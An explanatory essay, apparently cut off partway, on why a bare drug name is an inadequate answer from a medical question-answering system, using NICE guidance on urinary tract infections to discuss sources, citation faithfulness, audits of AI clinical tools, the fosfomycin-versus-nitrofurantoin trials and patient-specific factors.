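# Why the name of a drug is not enough: source, patient, dose, local resistance and cost in antibiotic recommendations

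## The question of which antibiotic to give for a urinary infection

A medical question-answering system is a computer program that answers questions about diagnosis or treatment from the medical literature. It can name a suitable drug without giving a clinician enough information to prescribe it safely. In *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?*, Kell, Marshall and colleagues (2021) gave the example of a clinician who asks, "Which antibiotic should I use for urinary tract infections?" and receives the answer "trimethoprim 200mg". Trimethoprim is a standard antibiotic for bladder infections in Britain, and Kell and colleagues accepted the answer as reasonable but argued that a clinician could not act on it.

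"Trimethoprim 200mg" is a factoid answer, meaning a word or short phrase, such as a drug name, without source, conditions or reasons. Most systems that drew on the medical literature at the time gave a yes or no, a factoid, a list or a definition, without justification. A clinician also needs to know where the advice comes from, whether it suits the patient's age and other illnesses, whether local bacteria are resistant to the drug, what it costs and whether it is available.

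### Urinary tract infections and empirical treatment

A urinary tract infection (UTI) is a bacterial infection of the bladder, the kidneys or the tubes that connect them. When it stays in the bladder, doctors call it cystitis or a lower UTI. Bacteria from the gut enter the urethra, the tube that carries urine out of the body, and travel upwards. The usual symptoms are pain when urinating, a frequent and urgent need to urinate, cloudy urine and an ache in the lower abdomen. Fever or pain in the side suggests that the infection has reached the kidneys (pyelonephritis), which is more serious and needs different treatment.

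Around half of all women have at least one urinary tract infection (UTI) in their lives, according to Channel 4 News' *How chronic UTI sufferers are being failed by the NHS* (2026). Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, reported that lower UTIs accounted for seven million of the 31.4 million antibiotic prescriptions in England in 2019/20.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes national treatment guidelines for England. The draft evidence review for its *Urinary tract infection (lower)* (2018) attributes 70 to 95% of uncomplicated cases to one species, *Escherichia coli*. The species is therefore fairly easy to guess, but its strains differ in which drugs stop them, and only a laboratory can determine which strain a patient has. In NICE's *Point-of-care tests for urinary tract infections to improve antimicrobial prescribing* (2023), the committee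 said a laboratory culture takes 24 to 72 hours, or up to a week when transport or processing is delayed. Clinical experts told the committee that patients have often finished their first course of antibiotics before the results arrive.

Doctors therefore usually start treatment before the laboratory has identified the bacterium and the drugs that stop it, which is called empirical treatment. One faster test, the Astrego PA-100 analyser, can try the bacteria in a urine sample against five antibiotics, including trimethoprim, in 30 to 45 minutes. NICE considered it promising but declined to recommend early routine use without more evidence. Tomlinson, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Point-of-care tests for urinary tract infections to reduce antimicrobial resistance*, found very little research on any of the rapid tests.

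When the laboratory does report, it labels the bacterium separately for each drug. European laboratories follow *Definitions of S, I and R*, from the European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST). A bacterium is susceptible to a drug if treatment at the standard dose has a high likelihood of success. It is resistant if treatment will probably fail even when the bacterium is exposed to more of the drug than usual. A middle label, "susceptible, increased exposure", means that success is likely because the dose is higher or because the drug concentrates at the site of infection. EUCAST counts this label as susceptible. Because all three labels describe the probability of success or failure at some level of dosing, the drug's name is not enough even with a laboratory result.

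Patients recover sooner if the bacterium is sensitive to the antibiotic they take. In a British primary care study in the NICE evidence review, women with at least moderately severe symptoms recovered after an average of 3.3 days if the bacterium was sensitive and 4.7 days if it was resistant. Infected women who took no antibiotic recovered after 4.9 days, so a drug that the bacterium resisted was hardly better than none. A second British study found a wider gap, with a median of 4 days if the bacterium was sensitive and 7 days if it was resistant.

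### The guideline entry beside the short answer

The guideline is NICE's *Urinary tract infection (lower)* (NG109, 2018). In April 2019, NICE checked it against a national report on resistance and found no new evidence that affected the recommendations. NICE reissued the visual summary in May 2025. For women who are not pregnant, the current text gives the same drugs, doses and course lengths as the July 2019 edition of that summary, *UTI (lower)*, which Kell and colleagues cited. The table shows the entry beside the short answer.

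| | Short answer | NICE entry, non-pregnant women aged 16 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Trimethoprim | Nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim |
| Condition | None | Nitrofurantoin if kidney function allows; trimethoprim if the risk of resistance is low |
| Amount per dose | 200 mg | Trimethoprim 200 mg; nitrofurantoin 100 mg in modified-release form |
| Frequency | None | Twice a day |
| Length | None | 3 days |
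| If symptoms have not improved after at least 48 hours | None | Nitrofurantoin if not already used, pivmecillinam or fosfomycin |

The short answer gives the right drug and amount. In their paper, Kell and colleagues quoted only the nitrofurantoin line of the entry, which could lead a reader to think that trimethoprim was a mistake, but it is a first choice under a certain condition. The short answer omits that condition, how often to take the drug, how long to take it, and the alternative.

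The missing condition, a low risk of resistance, matters most because a clinician needs further facts to check it. NICE regards low resistance as more likely if the patient has not taken trimethoprim in the past three months, if an earlier urine culture suggested susceptibility, and in younger people in areas where local data show little resistance. The risk is higher after recent use of the drug and in older people in residential care. The prescriber also needs the frequency and length of treatment, which are simpler. The full course for a woman is six doses of 200 mg.

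### The argument, premise by premise

Kell and colleagues first argue that an answer is only as reliable as the document it comes from. A clinician can rely on a methodologically sound national guideline but can often ignore an editorial or a case report that gives one expert's opinion. "Trimethoprim 200mg" would look the same whichever it came from. The answer must also be copied accurately and apply to the right illness, since a dose for another infection would look just as plausible on the screen.

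They also argued that the best treatment depends on the patient, and gave age and impaired kidneys as examples. The rest of NG109 supports this, with separate tables for four groups of patients. A man takes the same dose of trimethoprim as a non-pregnant woman, but for seven days instead of three. Trimethoprim is not a listed choice for pregnant women. An eight-year-old takes 100 mg at a time, or an amount based on body weight. The clinician's question about "urinary tract infections" covers all of these patients, but "200mg" for three days is correct for only some of them.

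The choice of antibiotic also depends on place and time, because resistance varies between areas and changes over the years. One of the hypothetical clinicians in the 2021 paper works in Nottingham, where the Nottinghamshire Area Prescribing Committee's guide recommends nitrofurantoin first. Trimethoprim is the second-line drug, for patients under 65 with no risk factors for resistance. A Nottingham doctor who followed the factoid answer would unknowingly prescribe the local second choice.

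National and international advice also changes. Nelson (2026), in *Recent Guideline Updates in the Management of Urinary Tract Infections*, counted new or updated guidelines from four medical groups within 18 months. One of the largest changes was to how the infections are classified. The older definitions relied on anatomy and risk factors, while the newer ones separate localized from systemic infection. If an answer has no date, readers can't tell which classification it follows.

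The paper mentions cost and supply in a single clause and gives no figures. NICE's entries take some account of both. If two antibiotics suit a child equally well, NICE advises prescribing the cheaper one. If modified-release nitrofurantoin is unavailable, the adult dose is 50 mg of the ordinary form four times a day.

Answering "which antibiotic" with only a drug name also assumes that the patient needs an antibiotic now, when they may not need one yet, or at all. For non-pregnant women, NICE allows a back-up prescription, which the patient uses only if symptoms do not start to improve within 48 hours or if they get worse. The evidence comes from a trial of 309 women that compared five strategies. Women in the immediate-antibiotic group took trimethoprim, 200 mg twice a day for three days, unless they were allergic to it. According to NICE's *Cystitis*, the notes to a decision aid for patients,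 symptoms that were at least moderately bad lasted 3.54 days in that group and 3.96 days in the back-up group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the two groups had only 66 and 62 women, the trial excluded anyone who needed antibiotics at once, and NICE graded the evidence on duration as very low quality. Antibiotics do work against cystitis. Across four placebo-controlled trials, 61.8% of women who took antibiotics had no symptoms after treatment, compared with 25.7% of those on placebo. In another trial, women who began with the painkiller ibuprofen had a heavier symptom burden in the first week than women who took the antibiotic fosfomycin, though only 31.1% of the ibuprofen group went on to use antibiotics.

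Serious harm from waiting seems rare in otherwise healthy women. NICE reports kidney infection in 0.75% of those on placebo. So the choice between treating now and waiting depends on how bad the symptoms are, how the patient feels about side effects, and how much weight she and her doctor give to slowing resistance. But NICE recommends an immediate prescription for men, pregnant women and children.

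Kell and colleagues end by arguing that a system must take all these factors into account and let the clinician see that it has done so, or the clinician will lack the confidence to follow the advice. The paper offers little evidence that doctors trust an answer more when they can see its basis. Unlike the claims that treatment varies with age or place, this one is about behaviour and cannot be checked in a guideline.

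### The six criteria

From this argument Kell and colleagues drew six criteria for a medical question-answering system, which they phrased as questions. In plain words:

1. **Reliable sources.** The system should prefer guidelines and systematic reviews (studies that gather and assess all the research on a question) to single studies and expert opinion. It should not treat every paper as equal.
2. **Guidance.** Clinicians often ask "Should I...?", so the reply should recommend an action and attribute it, along the lines of "review X suggests the following", and should avoid an absolute yes, no or name.
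3. **Usefulness where the clinician works.** The system should allow for drug supply, resistance, funding and local practice. In the paper's example, a Nottingham clinician asks about bone scans for men on hormone treatment for prostate cancer, and the best match is a guideline from a hospital in the Wirral, where scans may be easier or harder to get.
4. **Enough rationale.** The reply should include a passage from the source, preferably word for word, so that the reader can compare it with the answer.
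5. **Proper handling of conflict.** Three reviews of spinal manipulation for headache disagree, one in favour and two inconclusive. The system should show the disagreement and, ideally, put the most rigorous review first.
6. **Honest uncertainty.** If the evidence is weak, absent or contradictory, the system should tell the clinician so and, where appropriate, hold back from advice.

The third criterion matters most for the UTI question because it brings in local resistance. None of the six criteria explicitly requires the answer to fit the individual patient, although the second or third could be read that way. Kell and colleagues briefly mention age and kidney function in their example and ask for datasets with patient details, but a system could satisfy the wording of all six criteria and still recommend trimethoprim to a pregnant woman.

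The paper did not test its criteria, which it said "need to be empirically tested" through design work with users and research in real clinical practice. It predicted that a system built on them would be more trustworthy. In support, it cited one earlier finding, that users of question-answering systems prefer a paragraph to a short phrase, but this preference does not show that such a system would lead to better prescriptions. None of the nine systems and datasets it reviewed dealt with conflicting evidence or told clinicians about uncertainty, so in 2021 there was no complete system to test.

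### How often clinicians ask, and how long they look

Which antibiotic to give for a urinary infection is a typical clinical question. *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2000) sorted 1,396 questions from 152 primary care doctors in Iowa and Oregon into 64 types. The most common type was "What is the drug of choice for condition x?", with 150 questions, or 11%.

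The ranking depends a good deal on how the questions are classified. Most of those questions (1,101) came from an earlier study of Iowa family doctors, *Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 1999). In that study's own classification, the top three types were the cause of a symptom, the dose of a drug and the management of a condition, and drug of choice was not among them. When eleven people coded the same 100 questions with the later scheme, they agreed 55% of the time. The ranking also depends on the setting. In *Evaluation of an electronic consultation service in psychiatry for primary care providers*, drug of choice made up 39.1% of the questions. Across these studies, doctors very often want to know which drug to use and how much of it.

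*Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman, 2014) pooled eleven studies with 7,012 questions. Clinicians raised 0.57 questions per patient, pursued 51% of them, and found answers to 78% of those they pursued, so about four questions in ten were answered. Roughly a third of the questions concerned drug treatment. The main obstacles were lack of time and doubt that a useful answer existed.

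In *Patient-care questions that physicians are unable to answer*, primary care physicians failed to find answers to 237 of the 585 questions they pursued (41%). One of the three most common kinds of unanswered question took the form "What is the management of X, given Y?", where Y is a qualifying condition. Ely and colleagues had already noticed in 2000 that reference works often explained how to treat heart failure but not how to treat it in a patient whose kidneys were also failing. Doctors can easily look up which antibiotic to give for a UTI, but which one to give a patient who also has poor kidney function and took trimethoprim last month is the kind of question on which they get stuck, and a factoid answer doesn't help with it.

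A longer answer could include the source, conditions, dose and alternatives, but studies of clinicians suggest that doctors have little time to read one. The Iowa doctors spent a mean of 118 seconds and a median of 60 on each question they pursued, and a mean of only 74 seconds on prescribing questions. They started a formal literature search for two questions out of 1,101. Ely and colleagues concluded that busy family doctors need "bottom line" answers, quickly. These observations date from 1996 and 1997, when doctors usually relied on textbooks and colleagues. Software can now find a passage far faster than a doctor with a book, but the doctor still has to read it. If the Iowa doctors' habits still hold, a recommendation with all these details has to be readable in about a minute.

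## Where a recommendation comes from and whether the source supports it

A clinician short of time cannot read a whole guideline, so an answer's brief description of its source must be accurate. The description can be wrong about provenance, quality, faithfulness or currency. Provenance is which document a statement comes from, who issued it, and its date and version. Quality is how much weight that kind of document deserves. Faithfulness is whether the document contains what the answer attributes to it. Currency is whether the advice still stands. The table gives four answers for a non-pregnant woman with cystitis, each with a single fault.

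| Fault | Answer and source | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | "Trimethoprim 200 mg twice a day for 3 days if the risk of resistance is low", no source | The advice matches NICE's guideline, but the clinician cannot tell it from a guess |
| Quality | The same advice, with a correct reference to a recent case report | One patient's recovery is weak evidence about the next patient |
| Faithfulness | "Trimethoprim 200 mg twice a day for 7 days", with a reference to NICE's current guideline | Seven days is NICE's course for men; women take three |
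| Currency | "One dose of fosfomycin works as well as nitrofurantoin", with a correct reference to a sound review from before 2018 | Later trials found nitrofurantoin more effective |

The faithfulness error is probably the hardest to notice, because the reference is real, authoritative and up to date. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation from AI, similarly separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. An ordinary reference list often answers only the first question, and sometimes doesn't answer even that one.

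### How medicine ranks sources

Evidence-based medicine, which bases treatment on rigorous research, ranks systematic reviews above single trials because a chance result or a badly run trial has less influence when trials are combined. A guideline panel starts from such reviews and adds judgements about harms, cost and resistance, so a good national guideline ranks highest. Single randomised trials rank below both, followed by studies that observe patients without assigning treatments, then case reports and expert opinion.

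The ranking is only a rough guide, because a guideline can contain recommendations that are based on very little evidence. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is more precise. Assessors rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, such as how long symptoms last, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Assessors lower the rating if flaws in the studies could have biased the result, the studies disagree, the patients or treatments differ from those in question, the estimate is imprecise, or unfavourable results probably went unpublished. They can raise the rating for observational studies, for example when an effect is very large.

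NICE based its advice on back-up antibiotic prescriptions for non-pregnant women on a randomised trial. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high, but NICE rated this trial's evidence on the duration of symptoms as very low, three steps down. The trial's groups were small, which made the estimate imprecise. It also excluded women who needed antibiotics immediately, and NICE repeats this limit in the recommendation itself.

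The wording of a recommendation also shows how certain it is. NICE writes "offer" when it is more certain of a benefit and "consider" when the evidence is less clear. It tells doctors to "consider" a back-up or immediate antibiotic for a non-pregnant woman, but to "offer" an immediate one to a man or a pregnant woman. If a system turns both into "give an antibiotic", it has the right guideline and the right drug, but the clinician can't see how certain NICE was.

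### Measuring whether citations support an answer

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by splitting an answer into statements and checking each against its references. *DocLens* (2023), a method for scoring medical text written by language models, uses two measures:

**Citation recall** = statements that their cited sources fully support ÷ all statements

**Citation precision** = citations that a statement needs ÷ all citations

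A statement counts towards recall if its cited sources together fully support it. If they do, each citation counts towards precision if it fully supports the statement alone, or if the other sources would not fully support the statement without it.

Suppose a system gives five statements about a woman with cystitis and draws on four references:

- A is NICE's guideline, NG109.
- B is the notes to NICE's decision aid, *Cystitis*.
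- C is a Spanish trial by Llor, Monfà and colleagues (2026), *Clinical and bacteriological effectiveness of three different short-course antibiotic regimens*, which found nitrofurantoin more effective than one dose of fosfomycin.
- D is EUCAST's definitions of susceptible and resistant.

| Statement | Cited | Supported? | Citations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim 200 mg twice a day for 3 days is a first choice if the risk of resistance is low | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
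| Resistance is less likely if she has not taken trimethoprim in the past 3 months | A, D | Yes, by A alone | 1 of 2 |
| With immediate antibiotics, moderately bad symptoms last about three and a half days | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| One dose of fosfomycin works as well as five days of nitrofurantoin | C | No | 0 of 1 |
| She should seek help if symptoms do not improve within 48 hours of starting the drug | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |

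Citation recall is 4/5, or 80%. The answer has four references but six citations, because it cites A three times. Four of the six citations are needed, so precision is 4/6, or 67%.

If the system deleted the citations of C and D, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 80%, but the false statement about fosfomycin would remain, now without a reference that readers could check it against. Both measures also weigh every statement equally, although a mistake about which drug works matters more than one about how long symptoms last. Neither measure reflects the quality or date of a source, so an answer that faithfully cites five case reports can score 100% on both.

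### What audits have found

The simplest check is whether the reference exists. General-purpose language models without access to a library have a poor record on this. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers checked the references that five systems gave in answers about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references as fabricated, and five of ChatGPT-4o's 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 were mentions of a guideline too vague to look up. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians that searches the medical literature before it writes, gave 47 references, all of them verifiable.

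A newer general model also made many errors in citation details. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found 49% fully correct. This result looks worse than it is because a small typing error counted as much as a wrong paper. But the study did not check whether the papers supported the recommendations, so 49% is an upper limit on the share of references that were both fully correct and supportive.

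In a larger study, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that the tool returned for 150 standard prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They also did not establish whether the references supported the answers.

Audits that check whether sources support the claims citing them give lower figures. SourceCheckup, an evaluation method published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in language models' responses. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup showed that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents first.

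*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) audited the medical summaries that Google shows above its search results. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts statements into supported and unsupported, compared each paragraph or bullet with its own citations and found support for 47.1%. Because the classifier makes mistakes, the study applied the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test:

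corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of supported statements that the classifier recognises, and specificity is the share of unsupported statements that it rejects. The corrected figure is 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.3 to 68.6%. The uncorrected interval was about two points wide, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the classifier. Google writes these summaries for the public, and a clinical tool might do better.

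Human judges provide a firmer test. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added a biomedical citation task in 2024. Five teams submitted 30 sets of answers to 65 health questions, citing abstracts from a collection of about 20.7 million in PubMed (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*). Assessors labelled each cited abstract as supporting the sentence, contradicting it, neutral or not relevant. From these labels the organisers calculated citation coverage, the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation, and the citation support rate, the share of citations that support their sentence. For the cystitis answer above, these are 80% and 67%, the same as recall and precision. The TREC measures would differ from recall and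 precision if a statement needed two documents together to support it, because the assessors judged each document separately.

The system with the highest coverage, 92%, had a support rate of 74%, while the system with the highest support rate, 80%, had 83% coverage. Even the latter attached one citation in five to a sentence that the cited abstract did not support. Yet most of the submissions gave acceptable answers to more than 90% of the questions, so an answer can be generally acceptable and still have many citations that don't support it.

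The 2025 round limited answers to 250 words and had 30 new questions, including one about which tests can confirm a urinary infection. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, report complete expert assessments for 17 submissions. One had a support rate of 92% but covered only 74% of its sentences, while another had a support rate of 79% and covered 88%. The lowest support rate was 23%.

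The organisers also had a language model score the citations, and it was far more lenient than the experts. One submission had a support rate of 70% according to the experts and 94% according to the model. For the organisers' baseline system, the figures were 45% and 78%. Many published figures for citation support come from automated judges, and this comparison suggests that readers should not trust them unless the study has checked its judge against people.

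### Tools sold to clinicians

Few independent studies have examined the tools that doctors actually use. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of OpenEvidence, many of them narrow. It concluded that the tool avoided fabricated citations and did best on questions that guidelines cover, but sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited correctly. In a pharmacy journal, Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison also reported inaccuracies in OpenEvidence's answers to questions about drug treatment and in its summaries of sources, according to a librarians' notice, WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026). The tool also seems to fit some countries better than others. In *Promise or Precaution*, a small study by eleven clinicians in six countries, its answers to US searches were closer to management guidelines.

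Doctors who compare OpenEvidence's answers with those of general models seem to prefer its sourcing. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The systems were OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and the main test used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence. On source quality, the share of comparisons that OpenEvidence won exceeded the share it lost by 38.8 percentage points, its largest margin on any of the five criteria. It also led on how easy the answers were to verify.

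These ratings are weaker evidence about sources than they look. None of them tested whether a cited paper supported the sentence beside it. In the main analysis, the physicians saw the text of the answers without the citations, so they judged "source quality" from what the text mentioned. The results were similar in a smaller group who did see citations. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers hardly agreed on verifiability beyond chance (a kappa of 9%, where 100% is perfect agreement). OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey under a plan agreed with the researchers. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 149 finished the survey.

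Feng and colleagues discuss a study with the opposite ranking, in which general models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical criteria. They point out that its 12 physician graders all came from one institution and that its questions came from a company version of ChatGPT. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* describes a heated debate over a finding of this kind, and notes the lack of independent evaluations and of data on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes. The dispute extends to UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of an established clinical reference work.

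Developers' own figures tend to be higher. *Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) presents MIRROR, a system that answers endocrinology questions from a curated collection of documents, and reports 100% citation accuracy. A clinician who had not helped to develop the system checked a random 60 of 120 answers and found that every cited source existed, was accurately represented and supported the answer. Finding no failures in 60 answers is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. The questions were also in the style of a specialist exam, which leaves out many of the complications of a real consultation. MIRROR's answers to ten of the 73 treatment questions did not match the relevant guideline, so a system can cite its sources accurately and still depart from standard advice.

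### How a correct answer goes out of date

Trimethoprim was once a routine first choice for cystitis throughout English general practice. In 2014 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, put nitrofurantoin ahead of it because resistance to trimethoprim was rising. From 2017 NHS England offered money to local commissioning groups, the bodies that paid for health services in each area, if their doctors prescribed less trimethoprim relative to nitrofurantoin. NICE's 2018 guideline kept trimethoprim as a first choice only when the risk of resistance was low.

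The drug and dose in "trimethoprim 200mg" are therefore still correct, but the condition for using them has changed. When a language model is trained on documents from many years, some will recommend the drug with that condition and others without it, and an old textbook passage can look as authoritative as the current guideline.

Ranking documents by date does not fully solve this. NICE's 2019 summary still gives the current advice for non-pregnant women, while a magazine article from last month might repeat superseded advice. A system needs to check when the issuing body last reviewed a document and whether a newer version has replaced it. An answer could then cite "NICE NG109, 2018, summary reissued May 2025", which tells the clinician more than a single publication date.

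### A live disagreement over fosfomycin

Fosfomycin is convenient because the patient takes a single 3 g dose, while nitrofurantoin takes several days. When guidelines first recommended both, there was little evidence about which worked better. NEJM Journal Watch describes a 2018 trial that randomised 513 women in Switzerland, Poland and Israel to one dose of fosfomycin or to 100 mg of nitrofurantoin three times a day for five days. Fosfomycin was less effective.

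Llor and colleagues then ran a larger trial, SCOUT, in Spanish primary care between 2022 and 2024. They randomised 768 women with symptoms and a positive urine dipstick test to four treatments, and counted how many had lost all their symptoms by day 7:

| Treatment | Symptoms gone by day 7 | Difference from one dose of fosfomycin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fosfomycin 3 g, one dose | 109 of 185 (59%) | – |
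| Fosfomycin 3 g, two doses | 122 of 181 (67%) | 8.5 points (−1.4 to 18.3) |
| Pivmecillinam 400 mg three times a day, 3 days | 127 of 182 (70%) | 10.9 points (1.1 to 20.6) |
| Nitrofurantoin 100 mg three times a day, 5 days | 128 of 172 (74%) | 15.5 points (5.9 to 25.1) |

Only nitrofurantoin's advantage was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. Roughly one more woman was free of symptoms at a week for every six or seven treated with it. In an accompanying comment in the *Lancet*, Jesús Rodríguez-Baño and Pilar Retamar-Gentil concluded that five days of nitrofurantoin "should be recommended over a single 3-g dose of fosfomycin", as quoted in ContagionLive's *Nitrofurantoin Superior to Fosfomycin for Uncomplicated UTI* (2026).

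Moderate certainty, in GRADE's terms, seems a fair rating for this evidence. It starts at high because the drugs were assigned at random. But the women knew which drug they were taking and reported their own symptoms, and a woman who expects less from a single sachet may report more symptoms. *La fosfomycine en dose unique doit-elle rester un traitement de première intention* (2026), a review from Lausanne's university hospital (CHUV), notes that rates of bacterial clearance were similar in all four groups. This adds to the worry, since expectations affect a urine culture much less than a symptom report. The review also notes that recruitment stopped short of its target because the money ran out. Data were missing for 18 of the 190 women on nitrofurantoin and only 6 of the 191 on single-dose fosfomycin. If all of them still had symptoms, the rates would be 67% and 57%, a smaller gap in the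 same direction. The agreement with the 2018 trial helps, although that trial was open-label too.

The evidence is less certain for an English doctor because SCOUT did not test the course of nitrofurantoin that NICE recommends. NICE's course is six 100 mg doses over three days, while the Spanish women in SCOUT took fifteen over five days.

Official advice differs by country. Spanish guidelines recommend one 3 g dose of fosfomycin, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of short-course antibiotic regimens for uncomplicated lower urinary tract infections* (2026). In the Netherlands, the first choice is nitrofurantoin for five days and the second is single-dose fosfomycin, according to Veeva's trial record *Extended use of fosfomycin for the treatment of cystitis in primary care*. NICE also makes fosfomycin a second choice. According to the Lausanne review, current recommendations allow either drug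 first. US guidelines at the time of the 2018 trial offered nitrofurantoin, fosfomycin or trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. NEJM Clinician reported in 2026 that guidelines still recommended nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin, along with pivmecillinam, which US regulators had recently approved.

### What a system should do when good sources conflict

Kell and colleagues proposed showing the disagreement, with the most rigorous source first. This works for three reviews of the same treatment but is harder to apply to fosfomycin. A national guideline ranks above a single trial, so a system that sorted only by type of document would show a Spanish doctor the guideline and bury a trial from Spanish clinics that casts doubt on it. If it sorted by date, one new trial could outrank the guideline, even though the guideline panel had weighed resistance, side effects and convenience as well as cure.

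It would be better to show both the guideline and the newer trial and explain how they relate. For a Spanish doctor, the answer might read: "The national guideline recommends one 3 g dose of fosfomycin. It predates a randomised trial in Spanish primary care (*Lancet*, April 2026), in which 59% of women were free of symptoms a week after that dose, against 74% with nitrofurantoin 100 mg three times a day for five days." The doctor can read this in well under half a minute and then decide whether five days of tablets are worth it for this patient.

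Some disagreements are about values, and ranking the evidence better cannot settle them. According to the Dutch trial record, fosfomycin use is growing because the drug has few side effects and is easy to dose. Two people can accept all of SCOUT's results and still disagree about what to prescribe for a patient who is likely to forget her tablets.

A reasonable rule is to show a conflict between sources only when it could change the prescription. A Dutch or English doctor asking for a first choice doesn't need a note about SCOUT, because their guidance already puts fosfomycin second.

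Finding conflicts is harder than displaying them. In the 2025 TREC task, organisers gave systems 194 sentences from earlier answers and asked them to find abstracts that supported or contradicted each one. In the expert assessment, which covered ten of the questions, the best precision for contradicting abstracts was 8% and the best recall 10%, both from the organisers' baseline. So a system may display conflicts well but miss most of them, in which case the absence of a warning is little evidence that the sources agree.

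### The objection that clinicians rarely open citations

All this checking may seem pointless if doctors do not look at the sources. A minute or two per question hardly gives them time to open a guideline, find the passage and read the footnotes. *When fluency outpaces provenance* similarly describes verification as an extra task that comes after the interface has already given a convenient answer.

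*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of US and Dutch physicians, describes some ways doctors check a model's output. Some compared it with their own knowledge or gut feeling, or challenged the model with more questions. Others looked at the references, and one Dutch doctor chose the search tool Perplexity because it listed its sources. Checking references gave the doctors a sense of security. Interviews cannot measure how often doctors open a reference in a busy clinic, and people tend to make their habits sound better than they are.

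If doctors seldom click through to sources, the answer itself should give the source's name and date and quote the sentence that supports the recommendation. A doctor who reads "trimethoprim – if low risk of resistance" in NICE's own words has checked the most important condition without opening the guideline. Hospital pharmacists and developers, who have more time than the doctor, can also audit a sample of answers in advance. Quoting and auditing both depend on the system keeping an accurate link between each statement and its source.

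The objection also makes it more important that references support the advice. If references reassure doctors who never open them, one that does not support the advice is probably worse than none, because the doctor has less reason to check.

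## How the patient changes the choice of drug

An answer can cite the current guideline accurately and still name the wrong drug for a particular patient. Trautner, Cortés-Penfield and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Practice Guideline by Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA)*, reviewed 15 trials in infections that had spread beyond the bladder and found that antibiotics generally had similar cure rates when the bacterium was susceptible. Their panel concluded that the choice should depend on the risk of resistance, side effects, cost and antibiotic stewardship, which means treating patients well while slowing resistance. The patient's circumstances affect most of these.

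### Whether the infection has left the bladder

An antibiotic must reach the site of infection in sufficient concentration to work. The kidneys clear nitrofurantoin from the blood quickly, so it collects in the urine, where it can treat a bladder infection, but stays scarce in other tissues. In a kidney infection, the bacteria are in the kidney tissue and may enter the blood, and nitrofurantoin may not reach adequate levels in either. For this reason, Trautner and colleagues consider both nitrofurantoin and oral fosfomycin generally unsuitable for infections beyond the bladder. The case against fosfomycin is less settled, because small studies have used repeated doses of it, on varying schedules, for kidney infection.

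*Diagnosis of urinary tract infections* (2025), a guide for general practice from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), lists fever of 37.9°C or above, pain under the ribs, a flu-like illness, nausea or vomiting, and shaking chills as signs of kidney infection.

These signs change the choice of drug. NICE's *Pyelonephritis (acute)*, last updated in September 2024, recommends only one first-choice tablet without conditions, cefalexin. It recommends trimethoprim and co-amoxiclav only if a culture has shown that the bacterium is susceptible, and it does not list nitrofurantoin. Until a culture result arrives, a temperature of 38°C can therefore rule out both nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim, NICE's first choices for cystitis.

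### Pregnancy and its stage

Trimethoprim stops bacteria from using folate, a vitamin that the fetus needs early in pregnancy. Doctors avoid it in the first three months because of the risk of neural tube defects (malformations of the brain and spine). NICE's first choice for pregnant women is nitrofurantoin.

Nitrofurantoin may break down the newborn's red blood cells if the mother takes it around the time of birth, so NICE advises against it at term. The second choices are cefalexin, or amoxicillin if a culture shows that it will work. A system therefore needs to take into account the week of pregnancy, because nitrofurantoin is the first choice at 22 weeks but one to avoid at 39.

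### Men and the prostate

The prostate surrounds the urethra just below the bladder, and bacteria can infect it too. Nitrofurantoin is unlikely to reach effective levels there, so NICE advises against it for men whose prostate may be infected. For other men, nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim are both first choices.

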